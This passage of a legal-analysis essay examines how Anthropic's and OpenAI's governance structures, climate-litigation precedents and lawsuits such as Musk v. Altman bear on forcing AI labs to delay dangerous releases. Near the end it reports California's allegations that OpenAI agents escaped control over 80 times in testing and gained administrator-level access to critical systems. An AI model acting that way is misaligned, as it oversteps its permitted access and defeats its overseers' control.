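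They would still have to get past Section 365(b), as would investors who thought the board too cautious. Those investors are probably more likely to sue, because a delayed launch costs them money, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes mostly to people who own no shares.

### What Anthropic's charter promises

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, states the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Unlike the purpose in OpenAI's certificate, this benefit includes developing AI, so Anthropic's directors would find it harder than OpenAI's to argue that permanently leaving the frontier fulfils the company's purpose. But the word "responsible" supports a delay better than anything in OpenAI's statement of purpose.

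Anthropic did not expect PBC law to be enough. In 2023 it wrote that the law gives its board "legal latitude" to consider the public, and then described a second mechanism, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that would influence who sits on the board. Board membership matters because this latitude does little for the public if the directors do not want to use it.

### The trust and its directors

Most trusts hold property for people, who can take the trustees to court if they misuse it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by Anthropic's outside lawyers, explains that Anthropic's trust is instead a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage to achieve a purpose. It has places for five voting trustees. Because the trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, the trust agreement gave the right of enforcement to the company and to groups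 of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, but not to the public.

The trust holds Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect directors. At first it could choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three. Under the S-1, the Class T directors make up a majority of the board, and the trust can generally remove them. The prospectus describes the trustees as financially disinterested, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has a large stake in Group.

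But unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trust cannot halt a release. Anthropic describes the trustees' role as choosing directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, either. To stop the launch in the opening example, they would have to persuade the board or replace directors in time. On a five-seat board with three Class T directors, the launch would go ahead if one of them and the two directors outside that class voted for it.

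The trustees also need advance notice of decisions. Anthropic's certificate entitled them to it for certain major actions, but before the listing they got only five calendar days' notice of a transfer of half or more of the voting power. California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice of a change of control at OpenAI Group.

The public sees little of how the trustees use their powers. They have helped choose the board and recruited new trustees, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. They also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It is unclear whether they have ever removed a director or opposed a release. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's expertise would matter less if the directors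 had plenty of their own. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a safety and risk committee of two directors: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe. It protected investors from trustees who behaved badly, but it could equally have let investors remove trustees who were doing their job. The required majorities stayed secret until ailabwatch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported on a copy of the certificate obtained from the State of Delaware. The blogger thought the absence of anything alarming was slightly good news but still worried that the trust might be powerless.

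The public offering gave the founders more power. They now control a single Class F share that always carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors buy Class A shares with one vote each. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's stock of the same name. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

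This arrangement makes it much harder for outside investors to force a launch. But it gives the final say to people who are also heavily invested, and who could defend Anthropic's leaders against the trustees much as OpenAI's staff defended Sam Altman against his board in 2023. A purely selfish vote is less likely because employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. They would not keep the gains on those shares, though they might still want their charities to have the money.

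KSL reports that once most of the founders have left and their share has expired, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which slows down a hostile takeover. If the trust's Class T stock passed to another holder, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But they would owe only the ordinary balancing duty, and the new holder could choose directors who cared less about safety.

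### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains a milder warning than OpenAI's 2019 investment papers. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the company's purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when that hurts stockholders in the near term. The warning should help directors if they hold back a model and the share price falls.

Thezvi thinks the filing understates both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the warning would protect directors less well in a severe case. An investor who expected a few delayed products might have a fair complaint if Anthropic gave up its place at the frontier. The filing also makes restraint sound commercially risky. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic tells investors it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

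As for the public's interests, the prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". US securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a filing, so Anthropic's directors could not easily claim later that they had never considered the danger. But a general warning would not prove that they thought a particular model was too dangerous to release.

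Anthropic's accounts suggest that it can afford a delay. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the offering. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi puts its cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so the cash and investments alone would cover two or three years of payments. Thezvi estimates its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would shorten that period. On either figure, the company could survive losing a few months of sales from one model. A long withdrawal from the market would be much harder, because Anthropic would owe much of the money whether or not it used the computers.

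### The four forms compared

An ordinary corporation such as Meta has no public benefit stated in its charter, but its directors can still delay a dangerous product. They can usually say, often truthfully, that a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and the business judgment rule protects a decision made on those grounds. Under Delaware law, they have trouble only if they admit that the delay will leave stockholders worse off. In a 2010 case, the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense that the directors of craigslist, a classified advertising site, had adopted to protect its community-service culture from eBay, a minority stockholder. The court held that directors of a for-profit company could not openly pursue a policy of not maximizing its economic value for stockholders.

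| Organization | May, must or must not the board put safety before profit? |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit with a safety mission | Must, when profit would come at the mission's expense; directors have wide discretion over what the mission needs |
| OpenAI Group | Must, on safety and security issues, because its directors may consider only the mission; may, on other issues |
| Anthropic | May; must only if no sensible person would approve the more profitable choice |
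| Ordinary corporation such as Meta | May, if the directors expect stockholders to benefit in the long run; must not, if they openly accept a lasting loss to stockholders for the public's sake |

Even where the table lists "must", the directors can launch if they honestly conclude that launching is safe enough or serves the mission better. OpenAI Group's directors have fewer acceptable reasons for launching than Anthropic's do. Anthropic's directors could record that the risk was real but the revenue was worth it, and the law would probably protect them. If OpenAI Group's directors recorded the same reason, it would be evidence of a breach, unless the revenue was itself a way to serve the mission.

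### Publicity or permission

Critics can reasonably call the form mostly publicity. The skeptical Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the capitalized term "Company Purpose" in the 318-page prospectus. In the same document, the company says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve that purpose. The column adds that public stockholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run, which exaggerates only slightly, because their votes cannot defeat the founders' 50.1%.

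The law's reporting rule also supports the critics. Section 366 requires a statement to stockholders every two years about the public benefit, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Anthropic goes further by promising a public report every year, and the 2026 edition has a section on whether "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Yet its foreword opens with examples of useful things Claude has done, such as designing proteins and helping teams respond to Ebola. An ordinary company could describe its products the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause dangerous training, and nothing in the PBC statute required it to keep that promise.

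The strongest argument for the public benefit corporation (PBC) is that it removes a legal obstacle to restraint. This matters little for a short delay, which directors of an ordinary company such as Meta could also defend as good for business, but it matters more when restraint is expensive and has no commercial reward. Suppose a board wants to hold back a model for a year at a cost of $20 billion, and the public will never learn what disaster it avoided. Directors of an ordinary company could not honestly say that the delay would benefit stockholders. Anthropic's directors could admit the loss and defend it as a reasonable balance between the interests of stockholders and the public. The Delaware ruling of July 2026, which freed PBC directors from having to get the highest price in a sale, suggests that courts will take this permission seriously.

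The form also corrects a mistake that Hart and Zingales describe, which is directors' belief that the law requires them to maximize stockholders' wealth. A cautious director of a PBC can point to the statute when a colleague or an investor insists that the company must put stockholders' wealth first.

How a board uses this permission depends on who its directors are. Jesse Fried, a critic of both labs' structures, told Fortune (2026) that a governance arrangement has to work for the long term, so one must "imagine successors who are not as congenial". He was worried about OpenAI directors who might sacrifice investors' money, but a future Anthropic board could just as lawfully use its discretion to launch everything. Anthropic could prevent that by adding to its certificate a safety-only rule like OpenAI's, or a clause under Section 365(c) that treats a failure to balance as disloyalty. If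 the board proposed such an amendment, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would make it fairly easy to pass, and it would bind later directors for as long as it stayed in the certificate.

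## What climate lawsuits against boards and trustees show

A public benefit corporation's directors may put safety ahead of profit, but anyone who wants to force an unwilling board to do so has to persuade a court. The closest tests so far are climate lawsuits in which claimants asked judges to restrain a profitable business because of a long-term risk. In most, the two sides disagreed about what the risk required.

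| Legal route | Case | What the claimants wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to the company | *ClientEarth v. Shell* (England, 2023) | An order that Shell's directors adopt a better climate strategy | Dismissed before trial |
| Duty to the company | *McGaughey v. Universities Superannuation Scheme* (England, 2023) | A ruling that a pension fund's directors had no adequate plan for fossil fuels | Dismissed before trial |
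| Duty to a charity's purpose | *Butler-Sloss v. Charity Commission* (England, 2022) | Approval for the trustees' own plan to avoid certain investments | Granted |
| Duty to a charity's purpose | Complaints to US attorneys general | Action to make universities sell fossil-fuel holdings | No known order |
| Duty of care to outsiders | *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (Netherlands, from 2021) | An order that Shell cut its emissions by 45% | Granted in 2021, reversed in 2024, now before the Supreme Court |

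### Duties to the company

In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to sue Shell's 11 directors on the company's behalf. Shareholders need permission for such a lawsuit, called a derivative claim, because a company normally decides for itself whether to sue. ClientEarth had to show a prima facie case, meaning one that would win if the other side gave no answer.

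In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Mr Justice Trower (2023) explains that ClientEarth relied on two duties in the Companies Act 2006. Directors must do what they believe in good faith will promote the company's success for its shareholders, while having regard to other matters such as the environment. They must also use reasonable care, skill and diligence. ClientEarth argued that at a company like Shell these duties included six narrower duties, such as giving climate risk "appropriate weight" and adopting strategies likely to meet Shell's own targets.

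Shell aimed to reach net zero emissions by 2050, but ClientEarth said its directors had no credible way of getting there. According to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026), around 90% of Shell's emissions are indirect, such as from customers burning its fuel. Shell had no target before 2050 for cutting the total amount of these indirect emissions. It was also building 27 oil and gas projects with 2.48 billion barrels of oil. ClientEarth argued that this would cost shareholders heavily as the world moved away from fossil fuels.

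Trower accepted a prima facie case that Shell faced material risks from climate change, but he dismissed the claim because a serious risk does not prove that directors responded to it unlawfully. He concluded that the six specific duties did not exist because directors decide for themselves how much weight to give each consideration. ClientEarth had to prove bad faith to show a breach of the duty to promote Shell's success, and an honest belief would be a defense even if unreasonable. To show a lack of care, it had to prove that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's strategy.

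ClientEarth's evidence fell well short of this. Its main witness, one of its own lawyers, said he had no expertise in climate science, economics or oil prices, so Trower gave his opinions very little weight. ClientEarth also did not show that there was a universally accepted method for reaching Shell's targets. Above all, it had looked only at climate risk, while the directors had to balance that risk against everything else that affects a huge business. Trower called that balancing "a classic management decision with which the court is ill-equipped to interfere".

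The judge also objected to the order ClientEarth wanted, which would have required the directors to adopt a climate strategy that complied with their duties, because it was too vague for a court to enforce without repeatedly judging how Shell ran its business. He inferred from ClientEarth's holding of 27 shares that it was really pursuing its own policy agenda. Holders of about 0.17% of Shell's shares backed the lawsuit, whereas 80% of the votes cast at the 2022 annual meeting had supported the directors' progress on their strategy.

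In November 2023, Lord Justice Newey refused permission to appeal in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, adding that ClientEarth did not appear even to allege that the directors had acted against what they saw as Shell's interests. ClientEarth complained in *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) that the High Court had dismissed the case without considering its merits. The complaint is partly fair, because the case ended before ClientEarth could demand the board's internal papers. But Trower, the High Court judge, did examine the evidence ClientEarth had and explained in detail why it was too weak.

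*McGaughey* failed for a different mix of reasons. Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, two academics who belonged to the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), sued the directors of its trustee company over pension cuts and fossil fuel investments. *Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims* (McGaughey, 2025) describes USS as Britain's biggest pension fund. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the fossil-fuel claim was that the directors had no adequate plan for the financial risks of those investments. McGaughey and Davies said this breached the directors' duties to act within their powers and to promote the company's success.

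The academics argued that fossil fuel investments had lost the fund money or might do so, and according to the law firm Kingsley Napley they relied partly on *Financial Times* articles. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in July 2023. According to Climate Case Chart's *McGaughey and Davies v Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited*, it did so because the academics had not shown that the directors used their powers improperly, and because they should have sued directly for breach of trust. Lady Justice Asplin wrote that she was "surprised" they had chosen this form of action, because the first judge had warned them about its difficulties (quoted in USS, 2023).

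Because the academics brought the wrong kind of claim, their defeat is weak evidence about whether pension savers could win with the right kind. But both cases show that a duty to a company is awkward to rely on when the main concern is harm to the public. The claimants had to argue that the harm would also cost the company or the fund money, and the directors could answer that they took a different view of the finances.

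### Duties to a charity's purpose

Trustees of two English charities, the Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust, did not need to make that argument because their charities' purposes include protecting the environment. They wanted to exclude investments inconsistent with the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments set a goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The policy might reduce the charities' returns, so the trustees asked the High Court to declare that they were entitled to adopt it.

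Mr Justice Michael Green approved the trustees' investment policy in April 2022, according to a report by their barristers, *Landmark judgment on investment powers of charity trustees* (XXIV, 2022). *Butler-Sloss v The Charity Commission* (Somers-Joce and Koch, 2022) reports that he held that trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purposes. If trustees reasonably believe that an investment might conflict with those purposes, they may refuse it, but they should weigh the extent of the conflict against the risk of losing money. If they weigh these properly and adopt a reasonable policy, a court will not criticize them, even if the judge would have chosen a different one.

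The legal commentary *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees* concludes that trustees have more freedom to consider ethics than lawyers had understood. But in this case the judge allowed the trustees to do something they already wanted to do. Nobody asked him to force unwilling trustees to sell their oil shares. His reasoning would make that difficult, because trustees who weighed the same factors and kept the shares could claim the same discretion.

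By the same reasoning, the OpenAI Foundation's directors could accept a large fall in the value of its stake in OpenAI Group to hold back a dangerous model, provided they had weighed the loss properly. They could also follow the trustees' cautious example by asking the attorneys general whether they would object to a very costly restraint before imposing it. This would make it harder for investors to portray the decision as reckless.

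American campaigners have argued that a charity's purpose obliges it to sell its fossil fuel investments. After a Massachusetts appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by Harvard students for lack of standing in 2016, campaigners turned to state attorneys general. A Harvard group filed a complaint in Massachusetts in March 2021, and students at Yale, Princeton, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Vanderbilt filed complaints in their own states in February 2022. The complaints relied on a law, adopted in nearly every state, that requires charities to consider their purposes when they invest.

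No attorney general appears to have ordered a university to sell its fossil fuel investments. Harvard announced in September 2021 that it did not intend to make further direct investments in companies that explore for fossil fuels, but it had already faced years of protest, so the complaint may have made little difference.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did much more at OpenAI, largely because OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed them not to object. A university, by contrast, doesn't need a regulator's consent to keep its oil shares.

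### A duty of care to outsiders

Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, sued Shell rather than its directors. It argued that Shell owed a duty of care to people climate change would harm, and that this duty required the company to cut its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. In May 2021, the Hague District Court ordered Shell to reduce its net emissions by at least 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations and from the fuel it sells.

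The Dutch judges told Shell what to achieve but left it "total freedom" over how to do so. Two years later, Trower quoted those words when he rejected ClientEarth's claim that Shell's directors were breaching their duties by not preparing to comply with the Dutch order. He did so partly because of that freedom and partly because English law does not give directors a separate duty to obey foreign courts. A ruling against a company therefore does not automatically create a personal duty for its directors.

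In November 2024, an appeal court in The Hague dismissed all of Milieudefensie's claims. It agreed that Shell was obliged to reduce its emissions but refused to set a percentage. According to ANP's *Milieudefensie hoopt dat Hoge Raad Shell dwingt tot CO2-reductie*, the court reasoned that scientists did not agree enough on what an individual company had to do, and that an order would not be effective because other companies could take over Shell's fuel trade.

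Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Hoogste rechter buigt zich over historische Klimaatzaak van Milieudefensie tegen Shell* reports that Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, said the appeal court had considered a broad range of factors to find that Shell had a duty, but then looked only for scientific consensus when deciding what the duty required. In Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*, he argues that the court should have treated differences among scientists as a range from which to choose a figure. Dutch judges had chosen a figure from a range when they ordered the government to cut emissions in an earlier case brought by the campaign group Urgenda.

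This is a good reply to the first reason. If every expert estimate of the necessary cut lay between 35% and 55%, for example, disagreement about the exact figure would not justify requiring no cut at all. But a court would still need evidence that the range applied to Shell, not just to the world or the oil industry as a whole.

Milieudefensie also disputes that an order would be ineffective. It claims in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak* that a French court rejected the same argument in a recent case against the oil company TotalEnergies. It also accuses Shell of contradicting itself by warning that a cut would endanger energy supplies while saying that rivals would sell the same oil and gas. Shell could answer that replacing its supplies would take time, but a longer delay would make a cut more effective.

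The case was still pending before the Supreme Court on 13 October 2026, according to *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), a post on a blog about Shell. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, after an opinion from the court's advocate general. The court will decide whether the appeal court applied the law correctly rather than rehear the whole case.

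Milieudefensie has also started a second lawsuit, demanding that Shell stop developing new oil and gas fields. The law firm Freshfields had predicted such claims because the appeal court suggested that new fields might conflict with Shell's duty of care. Another firm, Loyens & Loeff, sees a wider shift from lawsuits over outcomes to demands for specific conduct. A judge can decide whether to stop a particular project without calculating a company's fair share of global emissions.

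### Which route gave claimants the most

Claimants had the most success with the duty of care to outsiders, which produced the only order against an unwilling company. After the appeal, Milieudefensie still has a ruling that Shell must reduce its emissions, but for now the ruling does not specify by how much, so Milieudefensie has little to enforce. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI also concerns harm to the public, but it does not depend on the directors' duty to OpenAI's mission.

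Only the charity route produced a victory that still stands, and the trustees who won it wanted to act. Claims based on a duty to the company failed in court. None of the three routes has produced a standing court order that forces an unwilling board or company to give up a specific amount of profitable business.

### Applying the cases to AI labs

OpenAI Group's directors would find it hard to rely fully on the English decisions in their defense. Trower dismissed ClientEarth's claim mainly because Shell's directors had to balance climate risk against many commercial considerations. Group's directors could not say that they had balanced a danger against stockholders' returns, because the safety-only rule forbids that balancing. Showing that 80% of stockholders wanted a launch would not help them much either.

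The directors would still have to balance many considerations within the mission, including a model's benefits, the danger of misuse and what rivals might do. A court could respect their judgment of these for the same reason that Trower respected the Shell board's. Anthropic's directors have an ordinary balancing duty, so their position is closer to that of Shell's directors.

A lab's own safety policy might help a claimant less than it seems to. ClientEarth argued that once Shell's directors had adopted a net zero target, the court could at least make them pursue it properly. Mr Justice Trower answered that adopting a strategy does not change the directors' underlying duties. On that reasoning, a lab's promise to run certain tests before each release would not by itself give its directors a duty to run them. The restructuring agreements and California's AI safety law are different, because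 public authorities can enforce them.

Shell's critics could also point to the temperature goals governments agreed on in Paris and to scientists' estimates of how quickly emissions must fall to meet them. Even so, the Dutch appeal court found too little agreement on how much of the reduction one company had to make. There is no comparable international goal for AI risk, nor any accepted way to calculate how many months of testing a model needs. A claim that OpenAI must develop AI at a safe pace would probably fail for the same reason as Milieudefensie's claim for a 45% emissions cut, or because the order would be too vague to enforce.

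A claim about one model could avoid some of these problems. A judge could order OpenAI to withhold a named model from customers until specified tests were complete, and could check compliance without supervising the rest of the business. The link to harm might also be clearer, because one model with a dangerous capability could cause a disaster by itself, whereas climate change results from emissions by millions of companies and households. But a claimant would have to predict that disaster from test results, while climate damage is already measurable.

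The Dutch court's point about other companies closely resembles the frontier argument. OpenAI's lawyers could say that if it holds back a model, a rival will soon release one just as dangerous. This defense was fairly natural for Shell, because drivers can buy nearly identical petrol from another company. It works less well for a lab with the most capable model, because nobody else can sell that capability until a rival catches up. If the nearest rival were six months behind, a three-month delay would protect the public during that time and let the lab build safeguards. If the rival planned to launch a similar model the next week, the delay might achieve very little.

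None of these rulings binds a court in Delaware or California, and American judges would have little reason to adopt the Dutch duty of care when interpreting a board's duties. The English cases might persuade them more, because English company law, like Delaware's business judgment rule, protects honest decisions. ClientEarth's failures show that anyone who sues a lab's directors would need independent experts or the lab's own safety findings, as well as proof of what the directors believed.

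## Who can sue, and what the OpenAI cases have decided

ClientEarth could challenge Shell's strategy in court because it owned 27 Shell shares. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so anyone who believes its directors are neglecting the mission needs another basis for standing.

| Who might sue | On what condition | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's attorney general | The Foundation is a Delaware charity, so her office can enforce its purpose | The office has to choose to act |
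| California's attorney general | The Foundation holds charitable assets in California and signed the 2025 memorandum | OpenAI could dispute how far California law governs a Delaware corporation's board |
| A sitting director of the Foundation | California's nonprofit law lets directors sue over a breach of charitable trust | Delaware law is less clear |
| A donor | The gift came with terms that a court can enforce | Most gifts come with none |
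| A stockholder of OpenAI Group | A large enough stake to sue under the public benefit statute, or an ordinary claim on the company's behalf | Most investors lose money when the company holds back |
| A member of the public | Usually none under charity law | Has to rely on a different law or persuade an attorney general |

A dissenting director would be the best-informed plaintiff, because she could have read the safety staff's findings before the vote. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a nonprofit director who sues may continue the case after losing her seat, so a board cannot end the lawsuit by voting her out.

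Delaware courts may be less willing to let a director sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on behalf of an ordinary company, partly because the company's stockholders could sue instead. The Foundation has no stockholders, so a Delaware judge might make an exception. Which state's law would apply is also unsettled. In its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) mentioned that question and the scope of his authority in a footnote, but did not address either in detail.

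### Why so much depends on one office

Directors rarely sue their own boards and few donors have the right to sue, so enforcing the Foundation's purpose depends mainly on an attorney general. California's, Rob Bonta, has been more active than Delaware's. In December 2024 one of his deputies reminded OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked how it planned to transfer them, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

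State charity lawyers oversee tens of thousands of organizations, and a case against OpenAI could occupy several of these lawyers for years, leaving fewer to investigate other charities. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, lists eight of his lawyers on its title page.

Outsiders can petition the attorney general's office but cannot force it to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) reports that more than 50 organizations asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI that April. According to the Economic Security Project, after the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, a coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to check whether the Foundation was keeping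 its commitments under the memorandum. Only Bonta and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so the coalition probably could not sue over a breach.

California also has a financial interest in the companies its attorney general supervises. According to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a successor might be more reluctant.

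If anyone could sue to enforce a charity's purpose, its rivals could use lawsuits to slow it down, which is a good reason to limit who can sue. Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that Bonta's office declined because it did not see how the case served the public interest. By then Musk owned xAI, a competitor. But with this limit, even a well-founded complaint may never reach a judge if the attorney general does nothing.

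### Musk's claims and the refused injunction

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it between $38 million and $45 million, depending on the account. He left its board in 2018, so he could not sue as a sitting director and had to base his right to sue mainly on his donations. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August.

Musk claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman "stole a charity" and unjustly enriched themselves by adding a for-profit arm, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. He also accused Microsoft of helping them through its investments. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles and undo the restructuring, but he did not ask it to delay a model.

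His main claim depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust, which would legally bind OpenAI to use the money for an agreed purpose. Fortune (2025) described this as the question that would decide the whole case. A donor may create such a trust by giving money on the condition that a charity stay nonprofit, but not by just hoping that it will.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion before trial. Musk had to show that he was likely to win, but she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). Musk had emails about the founders' intentions but no contract or gift agreement. There was also evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. But the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" it had sought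 his donations on specific terms, according to Courthouse News.

The judge found that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit (quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction*, 2025). She offered an early trial on the trust claim because of the public interest. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely reads the order as a sign that the judge would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing.

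In the opening example, a plaintiff would have six weeks to get a court to stop the launch, so they would need an emergency order. Musk failed to get one even though the judge accepted that the harm could be irreparable. A plaintiff with uncertain standing and an even chance of winning would probably fail too.

### What the trial covered

In May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers removed Musk's claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the claim closest to a director's duty to the mission. When the case reached trial in April 2026, it was mainly about what OpenAI had promised in return for Musk's money and whether its leaders had profited unfairly.

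OpenAI's lawyers argued that its mission had not changed and that a nonprofit board still controlled it. They also said that Musk's donations came with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm to compete with Google. The jury saw hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and meeting notes, and Brockman's personal diaries. Altman testified that it was Musk who had "jeopardized the mission", according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

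Some of the evidence bears directly on restraint, including Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested delays. But when Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, the judge replied that existential risk was outside the trial's scope. So even a verdict for Musk on every claim would not have settled whether OpenAI had to slow down. It might have established that donors' terms bound OpenAI to its nonprofit purpose, which would have helped later plaintiffs.

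### A verdict about timing

Before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided that the jury would consider whether Musk had brought each claim in time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that he had waited too long. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot".

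IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The first two dates fit limits of three and two years, counted back from Musk's federal complaint. The third fits a three-year limit, counted back from his amended complaint of November 2024. The jury found that Musk knew as early as 2021 about the conduct he was suing over.

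The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that the company "has been and will continue to be faithful to that mission", but the jury made no such finding. Musk's claim that he lost on a "technicality", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), is closer to the truth, but it understates the importance of time limits, which protect an organization from having to undo years of investment because a founder objected late.

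Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. As of late July he had not yet filed, and it is unclear whether he has since. xAI had an appeal before the same court, but in a separate case about trade secrets. If Musk appealed and won on timing, the merits would probably go back to Gonzalez Rogers.

The verdict does not prevent lawsuits over OpenAI's later decisions. A launch in 2027 would start a new limitation period for anyone with standing to challenge it. California also gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, ten years to sue over charitable property, so the time limits that barred Musk's claims would not necessarily bar a suit by Bonta. A greater difficulty for him would be explaining why he agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring.

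### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and Group over the Hugging Face incident, using laws that apply to any business. The complaint's title page cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He does not appear to have brought a separate claim for breach of charitable trust or of the 2025 memorandum.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, even when the dispute isn't between competitors. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. A public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI could answer that labs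 learn to control dangerous models by testing them, but it would still have to explain why it couldn't test them more securely.

Beyond Hugging Face, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents had gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The 80 cases are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. He also accuses OpenAI of "an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Critics of the board call this mission drift, but Bonta's accusation does not depend on OpenAI's mission.

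He is asking for court orders, the return of money gained unlawfully, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of misled customers. The court orders are more likely than the penalties to slow OpenAI down. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that they would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

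OpenAI denies that it has been careless since the incident. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on any of the allegations.

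### The four nonprofits' lawsuit

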